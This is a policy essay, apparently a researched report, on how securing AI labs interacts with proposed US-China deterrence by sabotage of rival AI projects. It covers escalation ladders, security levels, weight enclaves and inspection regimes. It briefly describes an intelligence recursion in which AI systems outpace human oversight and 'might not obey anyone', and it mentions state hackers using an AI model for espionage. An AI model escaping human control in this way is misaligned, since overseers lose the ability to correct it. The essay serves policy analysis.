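# AI lab security and deterrence that depends on watching rival AI projects

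## The question and the concepts it needs

AI lab security covers the measures that keep outsiders from stealing, observing or disrupting the development of advanced AI systems. Deterrence by sabotage is a proposed arrangement in which the United States and China dissuade each other from rushing to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) by watching each other's AI projects and being ready to disable them. The two conflict. If an American lab shut Chinese intelligence out of its offices, networks and data centres, China could no longer steal the lab's models, but it also couldn't check whether a dangerous project was under way inside and would have to guess. The United States would have to guess in the same way about a Chinese lab that kept American intelligence out.

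Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known version of the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is unclear whether this standoff could hold if labs were well defended. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the online AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, argues that Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than American ones because leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. If that is right, tighter security at American labs would reduce Beijing's view of American projects more than a similar effort in China would reduce Washington's view of Chinese ones.

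### What a rival might want from an AI project

A frontier AI project is partly heavy industry, because it needs specialised chips in very large numbers, and data centres to house, power and cool them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the hardware costs billions of dollars and that the buildings are so large and hot that developers cannot easily move them underground.

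The rest is people and information. Researchers and engineers have ideas about how to train a stronger model with fewer resources, and labs increasingly keep these "algorithmic secrets" unpublished. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone who copies the file can run the model, though running it at scale still takes chips. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

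A rival might want to copy such a project, to learn how far it has got, or to stop it. Copying requires the weights or the research ideas, which an insider can steal as well as a hacker can. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recalled an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents on chip design. Learning how far a project has got requires much less, because a few conversations with the right people might reveal how capable the newest unreleased model is and whether AI systems have begun to do the research themselves. To stop a project, a rival needs access to something it can sabotage, such as the training data, the power supply, the chip supply chain or the building.

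These aims are distinct in theory, but the same intrusion can serve all of them. A hacker who can read a lab's training logs may be close to reaching the weights, and perhaps to being able to corrupt the training run. The AI Frontiers commentary notes how little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing its secrets to get ahead. The targeted lab has no good way to tell which is happening, and may not know about the intrusion at all. *Don't Bet the Future*, an essay on what states can know about rival AI programmes, cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

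### Three kinds of hardening

"Hardening" here means any measure that makes an AI project harder to steal from, observe or sabotage. Much of the argument about hardening is flawed because writers use the word without distinguishing these three effects.

Protection against theft keeps rivals from copying model weights and research secrets. Typical measures are encryption, strict limits on which employees can access the weights, and staff vetting. Concealment, intended or not, keeps rivals from learning how far a project has got or what it is doing. Examples are a secret site and a research team that stops publishing. Protection against sabotage keeps rivals from degrading, interrupting or destroying a project. Measures include checking training data, installing spare power lines and putting the data centre in a bunker. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the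 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the security of weights, the security of algorithmic secrets and security against sabotage as separate problems. It also raises the question of whether some security might be harmful because it restricts what other countries can see.

Some measures protect against theft, observation and sabotage at once. Cutting a research network off from the internet makes it harder to copy the weights, read the internal results and plant malicious code. Other measures serve only some of these purposes. Backup copies of a half-finished training run help a lab recover from an attack, but they hide nothing and add one more thing to steal. Several leading Chinese firms publish the weights of their models, which leaves no weights to protect from theft for those models and helps foreign analysts judge how capable they are. A lab could also guard its weights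 closely while announcing how many chips it runs and how its models score on dangerous tasks. This distinction matters because, to the extent that real labs can prevent theft without concealing their capabilities, a state that fears theft and a state that fears surprise could both get what they want.

Protecting model weights against theft changes the strategic situation even if it conceals nothing. A short forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that better security makes winning a race more valuable because the loser is less able to steal the winner's weights. The post presents this as one plausible effect and does not claim that it outweighs the benefits. Delaney similarly argues that as long as the country that is behind can keep stealing, no large lead opens up, and that country has little reason to attack anyone's data centre. Secure weights could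 therefore increase the need for a deterrence regime without hiding anything the regime needs to observe.

### Deterrence, punishment and red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that evaluates the proposal using standard deterrence theory, defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching harmful consequences to it. The deterring state makes a threat, which works only if the other side believes that the state has both the means and the will to carry it out.

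Theorists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail. MIRI gives the example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response to the act, even if the act succeeds, as with a threat of economic sanctions. A threat to wreck a rival's training run is denial, while a threat to hit targets unrelated to AI is punishment. Hardening mainly weakens deterrence by denial. A government can bury a data centre but not its ports and power grid, so a rival whose sabotage no longer works can still threaten punishment. But strategists generally regard threats of punishment as more likely to escalate than threats of denial.

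The familiar case of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. This ability to retaliate is called a secure second strike. Missile submarines provide much of it because they are hard to find. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats better undersea sensing as a danger to stability.

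MAIM is named after MAD but reverses part of its logic. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that it rests on pre-emption, in which the rival disables the project before it succeeds, so nobody needs a second strike. Hardening therefore has a different effect. A hidden data centre destabilises MAIM because it may hold the project that the other side has promised to stop, whereas hidden submarines stabilise MAD by guaranteeing retaliation. The closer nuclear parallel is missile defence, which protects the country that builds it and weakens the threat that restrains that country. The superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972.

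A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger a response. It need not be exact. A Chinese attack on Taiwan is a red line even though the United States has long left open what it would do in response. But the deterring state must be able to tell when someone has crossed the line. For AI, the usual candidate is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. This may be hard to detect because, unlike an invasion fleet, a switch to autonomous research inside an existing data centre may not be visible from orbit.

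### Ways of watching

States can watch rival AI projects with or without permission. Espionage uses human agents or hacking to obtain secrets, and is the only unilateral method with much hope of reaching internal results and plans. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception, used to check compliance with a treaty without entering the other country. They suit things that are big, hot or noisy. A satellite can follow the construction of a data centre, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists as a research question whether outsiders could recognise a training run from signs such as the load on a nearby power grid.

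Negotiated transparency is disclosure that the watched state has agreed to, unlike what spies collect. One form is on-site inspection, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body make agreed visits. For example, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections at their civilian nuclear facilities (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). Other forms include data exchanges and monitoring equipment that stays on the site.

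Poor intelligence about a rival's AI projects can lead to two kinds of error. In one example from the AI Frontiers commentary, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project and invites retaliation. In the opposite error, analysts miss a new model architecture and do nothing until it is too late. Time pressure makes both errors worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term breakout time for how long a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of capability, and a rival has to detect the attempt and respond within that period. If the breakout time is two years, patchy intelligence can be enough, but if it is two weeks, even good intelligence may arrive too late.

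### Three claims about hardening

**Claim A is that hardening labs undermines deterrence**, because rivals lose the ability to watch a project or to sabotage it. Supporters of MAIM lean towards this view. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", and Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should stop short of the top level of lab security, which is meant to keep out the most capable states.

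The claim contains two mechanisms that can operate separately. A rival that can't see what a lab is doing may strike too early or not at all. A rival that can see but has lost its cyber options must choose between giving in and launching missiles, which is why Delaney expects weaker cybersecurity to make physical attacks less likely. Claim A holds only if rivals now get real insight or leverage through the routes that hardening would close, and lack a good substitute. If China learned about American AI mostly from published papers, product releases and satellite photographs, securing the labs would deprive it of little information.

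**Claim B is that hardening changes little**, because large data centres stay visible and vulnerable however well a lab secures its networks. For now, the physical facts favour this claim. Delaney describes computing power as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. A serious defence against physical attack would also take time and money that a state in an AI race would rather spend on its AI projects.

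Besides big buildings, Claim B requires that what outsiders can see corresponds to what they fear, and it may do so only loosely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, partly by using better algorithms. If the dangerous step is a modest amount of further training on an existing model, the building looks the same before and after. Rivals must also be willing to use whatever means of attack they still have. A state that can no longer hack a data centre but could bomb it keeps its deterrent only if the other side believes it would bomb it. The claim also weakens if developers learn to spread frontier training across many small sites.

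**Claim C is that hardening makes spying fail and so drives rivals to negotiated transparency.** A state that cannot learn about a rival's AI projects by spying has a reason to negotiate for access, and the rival has a reason to grant it if it fears being attacked because nobody can see what it is doing. Supporters of MAIM also hope for inspections, but *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand them, and hardening against sabotage reduces that leverage. MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular even without hardening, because the threat has to be tied to a red line, and the threatening state cannot monitor the red line until it has the transparency that the threat was supposed to secure.

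Claim C requires the most of governments. The blind state has to prefer bargaining to a pre-emptive strike, and the hardened state has to value reassurance enough to give up some secrecy. The two states need time to negotiate before breakout. Inspectors need methods that can settle the question without exposing what the hardening protects, since a lab that has spent heavily to keep its weights from China will not give a Chinese inspector access to them. There is also no agreement that the arms control model suits the technology. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across all areas), and proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel".

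More than one of the three claims could be true. Protection against theft might leave deterrence intact, as claim B holds, while moving a project into a bunker under a mountain weakens it, as claim A predicts. Claims A and C could also both be true if a frightening period in which rivals cannot watch each other's projects is followed by a treaty. In that case, most of the risk depends on how long that period lasts.

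### What kind of evidence there is

No two states have tested an AI deterrence regime of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes thinking about deterrence by sabotage as "nascent". Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and experts and found no consensus on what international security would require in a world with powerful AI. No interviewee expressed confidence that the best course is known.

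Most of the literature is strategic argument, in which analysts infer what states would do from what they want and fear. Such argument can expose contradictions, but it cannot show how often events occur. Delaney is unusually explicit about this limit. Using his own judgement, he puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment by American superintelligence at about 70 per cent, the chance that it then attacks at about 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States then backs down at about 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that such a dynamic slows AI development by six months or more.

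Formal models make the assumptions behind such judgements explicit and show which ones the conclusion depends on, but not whether they are true. Simulated crises add human players, who sometimes do things that the theory rules out, but whose countries are not at risk. Arms control history is the only body of evidence in which governments took real risks over what they let each other see. It mostly concerns missiles and uranium, which are far easier to count than research ideas. The present state of AI labs shows how much rivals could see and break today, which bears directly on claims A and B. Work on verification engineering bears on claim C, because it can establish whether inspectors could confirm a specific fact about a data centre while learning little else.

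## The proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which some strategists had proposed the year before. Under that plan, the United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to other countries. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, criticised the plan in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He doubted that the United States could count on a large lead. He also thought such a project would be impossible to hide, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Rivals would therefore know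 about the project while they still had time to sabotage it.

### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could speed up all its later military research, and so would reach new weapons well before anyone else. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that stopped whatever survived a first strike. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would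 take no comfort from a US assurance that American superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

The state could also lose control. The main danger the paper describes here is an intelligence recursion. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks gave the example of a lab with around 200 human researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 AI ones, each as good as the best people in the field and working at 100 times human speed. Humans could not closely follow work at that pace, and the resulting systems might not obey anyone. That would endanger every country, including allies of the one that started the recursion.

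A rival comes out badly in both cases, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely. This makes the argument more robust than many arguments about AI risk. A general who dismisses runaway AI as science fiction still has a reason to fear an enemy with a monopoly on superintelligence, and a scientist who doubts that superweapons are possible may still fear a loss of control. Both must believe, though, that superintelligence is achievable and that getting there first would matter enormously. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and they question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Much of the case for MAIM depends on whether that is true.

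### Why rivals would act first

Ordinary deterrence lets a state wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. On these premises waiting would not work, because a rival with a strategic monopoly could prevent the retaliation, and nobody could retaliate against an AI system that had escaped control. So a threatened state has to stop the rival's project before it succeeds.

The paper cites two nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that fear of a rival's breakthrough can lead people to seriously consider a preventive attack. They are weaker evidence that governments carry out such attacks, since the United States attacked neither country and both became nuclear powers.

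The argument also depends on sabotage being feasible. Besides the exposed data centres, Hendrycks and Khoja cite lax security at most labs and a supply chain for the best chips that is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. Even a buried data centre would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a state that paid for such defences might fall behind one that didn't.

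*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that accompanied the paper, makes the same case from the American side. It argues that if Beijing were ahead of the American labs and on the verge of a recursion, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. It adds that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to react the same way to an American project. The assured malfunction is "mutual" because each side could respond to the other's project in this way.

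### In what sense MAIM is the default

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM mainly as a description, and its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". On this view, the deterrent exists without a treaty or official doctrine because frontier projects are easy to damage and rivals have strong reasons to damage the dangerous ones. Any state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper, the threat alone could be enough to deter such a bid.

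But the authors' accounts of the timing vary. The paper's executive summary says that states are "already approaching" this dynamic, while TIME reports that the authors expect it to "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and not claiming that China already thought this way. He expected decision-makers to adopt this view as AI became more prominent.

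These statements fit together if "default" refers to the incentives and the vulnerability, which, according to the paper, exist whether or not leaders have noticed them. But a government is deterred only if it has considered that its training run might provoke an attack, however easy that attack would be. The paper predicts that governments will come to think in these terms, based on an argument about how rational states would behave.

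Hendrycks and Khoja later made this distinction clearer. They call the default "unstructured preemption", meaning that states would attack projects they feared, with no shared understanding of when or how. The paper's recommendations are meant to make this more orderly. MAIM is therefore partly a policy, because they think the urge to sabotage will arise by itself but governments have to work to make it stabilising. This matters for hardening, which can remove a project's vulnerability without reducing a rival's fear of it.

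### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions that a state can take one at a time. The nature of each action suggests that they also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the project. This difference matters more than severity for the effects of hardening.

| Rung | What it consists of | What a state must know to carry it out |
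|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival project is doing | Needs access to people or networks, and supplies the inside knowledge for later rungs |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrading the development of a model so that the result disappoints | Detailed inside knowledge, usually with continuing access |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupting a data centre or the services it depends on | Some technical knowledge of the facility, but little about the research |
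| Strikes on data centres | Physically destroying the hardware | The location |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking things unrelated to AI | Nothing about the facility |

The quietest forms of sabotage require the most inside knowledge, while a missile strike requires little more than the target's location. A lab that shut out foreign spies and hackers would therefore take away a rival's mildest options first and leave the most violent ones.

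The table covers only what a state needs in order to act. Deciding whether to act is harder, because a satellite image may not reveal a recursion, and a government that bombed a data centre based on the image alone would be guessing. Espionage is the bottom rung of the ladder, but it also gives a state grounds for using any of the others. Concealment therefore weakens the whole ladder, while protection against sabotage interferes with particular rungs and can leave a rival just as able to judge the project.

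Hendrycks thinks states would seldom need the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. He told Frazier and colleagues that air or missile strikes would be "pretty needless", since a state could instead disable the power plant that supplies a data centre. His view depends on cyber options remaining available, so he wants the United States to develop more of them.

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, sets out a similar sequence in "Superpowers and AGI", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes considers what the United States should do if China reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. He would begin with sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Bombs and missiles are his last option and carry the greatest risk of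 escalation. His plan is for a country that has fallen behind, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries before either reaches AGI. The article also mentions Iranian missile strikes on Amazon's cloud data centres, which TechRadar says knocked some American military capabilities offline. If so, a state has already shown that it is willing to hit data centres, although not to stop an AI project.

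### Keeping the standoff stable

The nuclear standoff did not look after itself, and the authors expect the same of MAIM. They therefore prescribe several kinds of upkeep.

Under the proposal, each side should know the other's escalation ladder. If Washington understands that Beijing might interfere with a dangerous training run, and that Beijing would regard this as a limited act, American officials are less likely to mistake the interference for the start of a war. The readiness to sabotage must also be common knowledge because a threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The proposal adds that large stocks of AI chips must be kept from terrorists and reckless regimes, since an escalation ladder helps only among governments that weigh the consequences of escalating.

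States should also be able to monitor and disable rival projects without force. TIME calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China hardly needs such an effort, because the United States is "basically an open book in terms of AI". If he is right, American intelligence has to catch up with China's before deterrence is fully mutual.

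"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes building large data centres far from cities, on the model of "city avoidance", the nuclear-era idea of aiming weapons at military bases instead of populations. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer bystanders. Hendrycks also argued that attacking a data centre's power plant would do less harm if the plant did not also serve a city. Remote siting is meant to make sabotage easier to contemplate. A threat to disable a data centre in a desert is more believable than a threat to disable one in a suburb, because carrying it out would provoke less outrage and retaliation.

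The most important measure for hardening is an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. The paper compares this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Even a technically unworkable fortification project could do harm, since a rumour of it might convince a rival that its chance to act was running out. The understanding mainly concerns protection against sabotage. The paper still recommends that labs guard their model weights, but chiefly against terrorists and other rogue actors.

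Some network security protects against both theft and sabotage, so the two kinds of protection are hard to separate cleanly. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves open how much ordinary security a rival would tolerate. Hendrycks was blunter in the interview, saying that information security good enough to stop a superpower would take many years, hurt competitiveness and make the situation less stable. An agreement covering only concrete and air defences would be easier to define than one covering computer security, but it would leave out the measures that most limit what a rival can see.

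Finally, states need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service such as a search engine or a chatbot, so that they don't sabotage a harmless data centre. Spies could help, but under the proposal states would ideally not depend on them alone.

### From spying to inspection

The paper sorts the ways to strengthen MAIM into four kinds, according to whether states gather information or disable projects, and whether they act alone or together. A state acting alone can spy on a project or sabotage it. States can also gather information together by exchanging data or admitting inspectors. They could also agree on joint means of disabling a project, so that shutting one down would enforce a rule instead of being a hostile act.

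The authors want states to start with unilateral methods and move towards multilateral ones. Unilateral methods are available at once because they need nobody's permission, but they are unreliable and provocative. Multilateral methods would give better information with less danger, but they have to be negotiated. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty as a case in which states chose to keep fewer secrets for the sake of stability. Its members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

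The threat of sabotage is supposed to push states to accept verification. A government that admits inspectors can show that its data centres are harmless. If it refuses, its rivals must decide whether to attack based on incomplete intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would set up verification without a strong reason of this kind. They also argue that no wary government would accept a halt on dangerous development unless it could detect and stop violations.

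Like claim C, the original paper expects states to negotiate transparency, but it expects them to do so while their projects are still exposed, because exposure is frightening and inspection is the better way to live with it.

The paper acknowledges that inspectors might carry off secrets, and suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspecting. They would examine code and activity on the site and report only whether the facility complies with the agreed limits. In principle, this could protect secrets that a human inspector would remember. The paper treats the idea as speculative. Both governments would have to trust the AI system, even though one of them would control the building in which it ran.

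### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* to answer six months of criticism, much of which argued that MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence. They mainly reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not need to meet the standards of a retaliatory system. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The earlier texts caused some of the confusion. The earlier paper's executive summary says that a grab for strategic monopoly would "invite a debilitating response", and TIME says that dangerous projects "will provoke retaliation".

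They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack, because it is pre-emptive. Retaliation requires attribution because the victim has to know whom to punish. Pre-emption only requires stopping the project, and a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. This argument is convincing when what deters the developer is the expectation that its project will fail. It fits less well with their proposal that states can use early, limited sabotage to tell a rival it has crossed a line. A developer that blames a software fault or the wrong country will not get that message.

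Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can succeed without preventing superintelligence altogether. They think it would help even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to divert resources from research to defending itself. Threats linked to especially risky methods might also steer it towards safer ones. They believe that, on most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. If it were faster, states could draw their red lines earlier, using whatever transparency they had built up by then.

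They present MAIM as a temporary arrangement, meant to hold off destabilising projects "for some years" until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify. Minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks had earlier suggested to Frazier and colleagues that states might permit the development of superintelligence on more agreeable terms, such as a multilateral project with clear sharing of the benefits, but only much later.

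The verified regime would still depend on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe transparency and verification as "backed by the robust threat of disabling advances that violate agreements". Inspections would replace much of the guesswork about rival projects, but a state that expelled the inspectors would still risk sabotage of its data centres. Projects would therefore need to stay vulnerable after a treaty, unless the parties found another way to enforce it. Supporters of MAIM would still object to fortified data centres, even with inspections.

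In the restatement, Hendrycks and Khoja are harshest on states that harden their projects and refuse to negotiate. If a rival did so after repeated warnings, they write, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". That inference is sound only if the hardening has no innocent explanation, but a government might protect a lab from foreign thieves, or from the sabotage it should expect under MAIM, without planning to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state too far behind to compete, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

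## The strategy's advice on lab security and its critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give AI labs two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together. They want labs to keep model weights from terrorists, who could use a capable model to engineer biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure, while staying open to rival governments' spies and saboteurs. A rival state might read a lab's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, or break into researchers' iPhones, and any competent security team would try to prevent both.

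The strategy recommends that labs have enough security to stop terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, which is roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's five-level scale. It advises against trying to stop a superpower, which would take SL5. Hendrycks has warned that security at that level would cause delay, make labs less competitive and risk escalation. The strategy's further argument is that labs would lose many of their foreign researchers, since a good number have family in rival countries or would fail a security clearance.

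Most of these reasons are about cost and would no longer apply if someone found a cheap way to reach SL5. Only the worry about escalation would remain, so the advice ultimately depends on it. Critics of MAIM share this worry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states may see few other ways to ensure their survival if cyberattacks and sabotage are not feasible, or cannot do enough damage to the project they fear. But the paper treats this as a weakness of the whole deterrence scheme, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as a reason not to harden labs.

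### What each measure does

The middle setting is possible only if labs can prevent theft without removing a superpower's ability to monitor or sabotage them. The table's entries on five security measures are inferences from how each measure works, because none has been publicly tested at a lab that a superpower was trying hard to penetrate.

| Measure | Theft | A rival's view of the project | Sabotage |
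|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Makes it harder for insiders to steal weights or ideas | Removes some informants | Removes some insiders who could do damage |
| Limits on copying weights out | Protects weights well, but hardly protects ideas | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Locked-down staff communications | Protects ideas, and weights only indirectly | Closes one of the best sources on progress and plans | Makes it harder to gather the knowledge that quiet sabotage needs |
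| Site cut off from outside networks | Protects weights well, and ideas too if researchers work inside | Hides most of the work but not the building | Blocks most remote attacks, but not insiders, tampered parts or missiles |
| Buried data centre | Very little effect | Hides some of the hardware, but probably not the digging | Blocks most air strikes, but not hackers or insiders |

Limits on copying come closest to what the middle setting requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending labs against the strongest states, puts the machines that handle the weights in an inner zone called a weight enclave. A physical limit caps how fast data can leave the enclave, even if every other defence has failed. This works because a model is a very large file. If the cap were one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would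 take about 93 days of continuous transmission, while a 100-kilobyte memo on the model's test results would take less than a second. A spy could therefore still report on the project's progress. A saboteur could also still send malicious code in, because the cap applies only to outgoing data.

Each enclave has to sit in a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites. If so, protecting the weights would keep frontier training concentrated in a few large buildings. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this side effect, because such buildings are easier for a satellite to find and for a missile to hit.

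Research ideas are much harder to protect without concealing the project. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of attacking them and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some ideas. Ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab can protect them only by controlling what its staff write, say and take home. But a rival would also learn from those messages how far the project has got.

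In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that labs needed strong security for algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for model weights. He estimated that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A lab that accepted his estimate would have to secure its communications early, and from then on rivals could no longer watch its work.

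Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, with deeper checks for people who have more access. A lab could vet only the few employees who handle weights, which would preserve many of the human sources that a foreign intelligence service might use. But the middle setting is meant to stop insiders, so it too requires some vetting, and the lab would lose some of its foreign researchers, though fewer than under SL5.

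At SL5, the whole research network, including remote offices, is cut off from outside networks. States may still be able to get in, since Aschenbrenner's list of what they have already done includes infiltrating an atomic weapons programme that had no outside connection. Burying a data centre does almost nothing to prevent theft, so labs could agree not to build bunkers without making their weights much easier to steal.

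The middle setting looks feasible as a selection of measures, but it is harder to describe as a level on RAND's scale because each level bundles many measures. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who devised the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), define SL4 as enough to withstand most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies, and reserve SL5 for the operations those agencies treat as top priority. A lab at SL4 would therefore keep out much routine foreign spying. A superpower could still get in with an exceptional effort, but it might need the routine spying to know that such an effort was worthwhile. A lab at SL3 with a strict cap on copying would suit MAIM better than one at SL4 on every measure.

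Security engineers already make some of these distinctions. The draft standard sets different construction rules for a facility depending on whether its operator mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also fears sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and the theft of research ideas.

### The gap between criminals and states

A lab that wants to stop criminals but not superpowers can do so only if superpowers are far more capable than criminals. AI may be closing that gap. Nguyen argues in *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a motivated individual with a frontier model can now do what once required an intelligence service.

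Nguyen cites several cases. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to spy on roughly thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and it withheld the model from general release. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in a single evaluation. Nguyen says this would have taken elite researchers years. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that AI-enabled operations by adversaries rose by 89 per cent in a year.

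None of these figures directly compares criminals with states. A state ran the Claude campaign, so it mainly shows that states can save labour. CrowdStrike's figure measures how often adversaries use AI, which is weak evidence of whether they can now break into better-defended targets. The Mythos results are more relevant, because access to unknown vulnerabilities is one of the main advantages rich attackers have over poor ones, and a criminal group with a similar model might soon find many of them.

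Labs can use the same models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. But Nguyen points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. According to an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, defenders are also likely to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, since they often have to evaluate a tool and get approval before installing it on critical systems.

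AI helps less with the other things that make states dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 has to withstand an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, state infrastructure, and access built up over decades. A government can threaten an employee's relatives or tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. A criminal with an excellent hacking model still can't do most of this. The gap between criminals and states is therefore probably narrowing much faster in software than where an attack depends on people or hardware.

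That is a problem for the middle setting, because keeping criminals out will require labs to close software holes that only states could once exploit. Closing them will also remove some of the remote access that MAIM relies on for its milder forms of sabotage. Superpowers would still have their human sources, but the middle setting is supposed to stop insiders as well, and a lab will struggle to block an employee who steals for criminals without also blocking one who works for the Chinese government.

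Sabotage raises the same difficulty. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) cites a Gladstone AI report that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. An extortion gang could easily afford that, so a lab that left such a weakness in place for China to use would leave it open to nearly everyone.

Lab security that keeps pace with criminals will probably block weaker states before it blocks the United States or China. Those two might still have enough access to deter each other, but a country such as Russia would be in a worse position. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a country might prefer war if it could neither steal from rival AI projects nor disrupt them.

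### The case for keeping superpowers out

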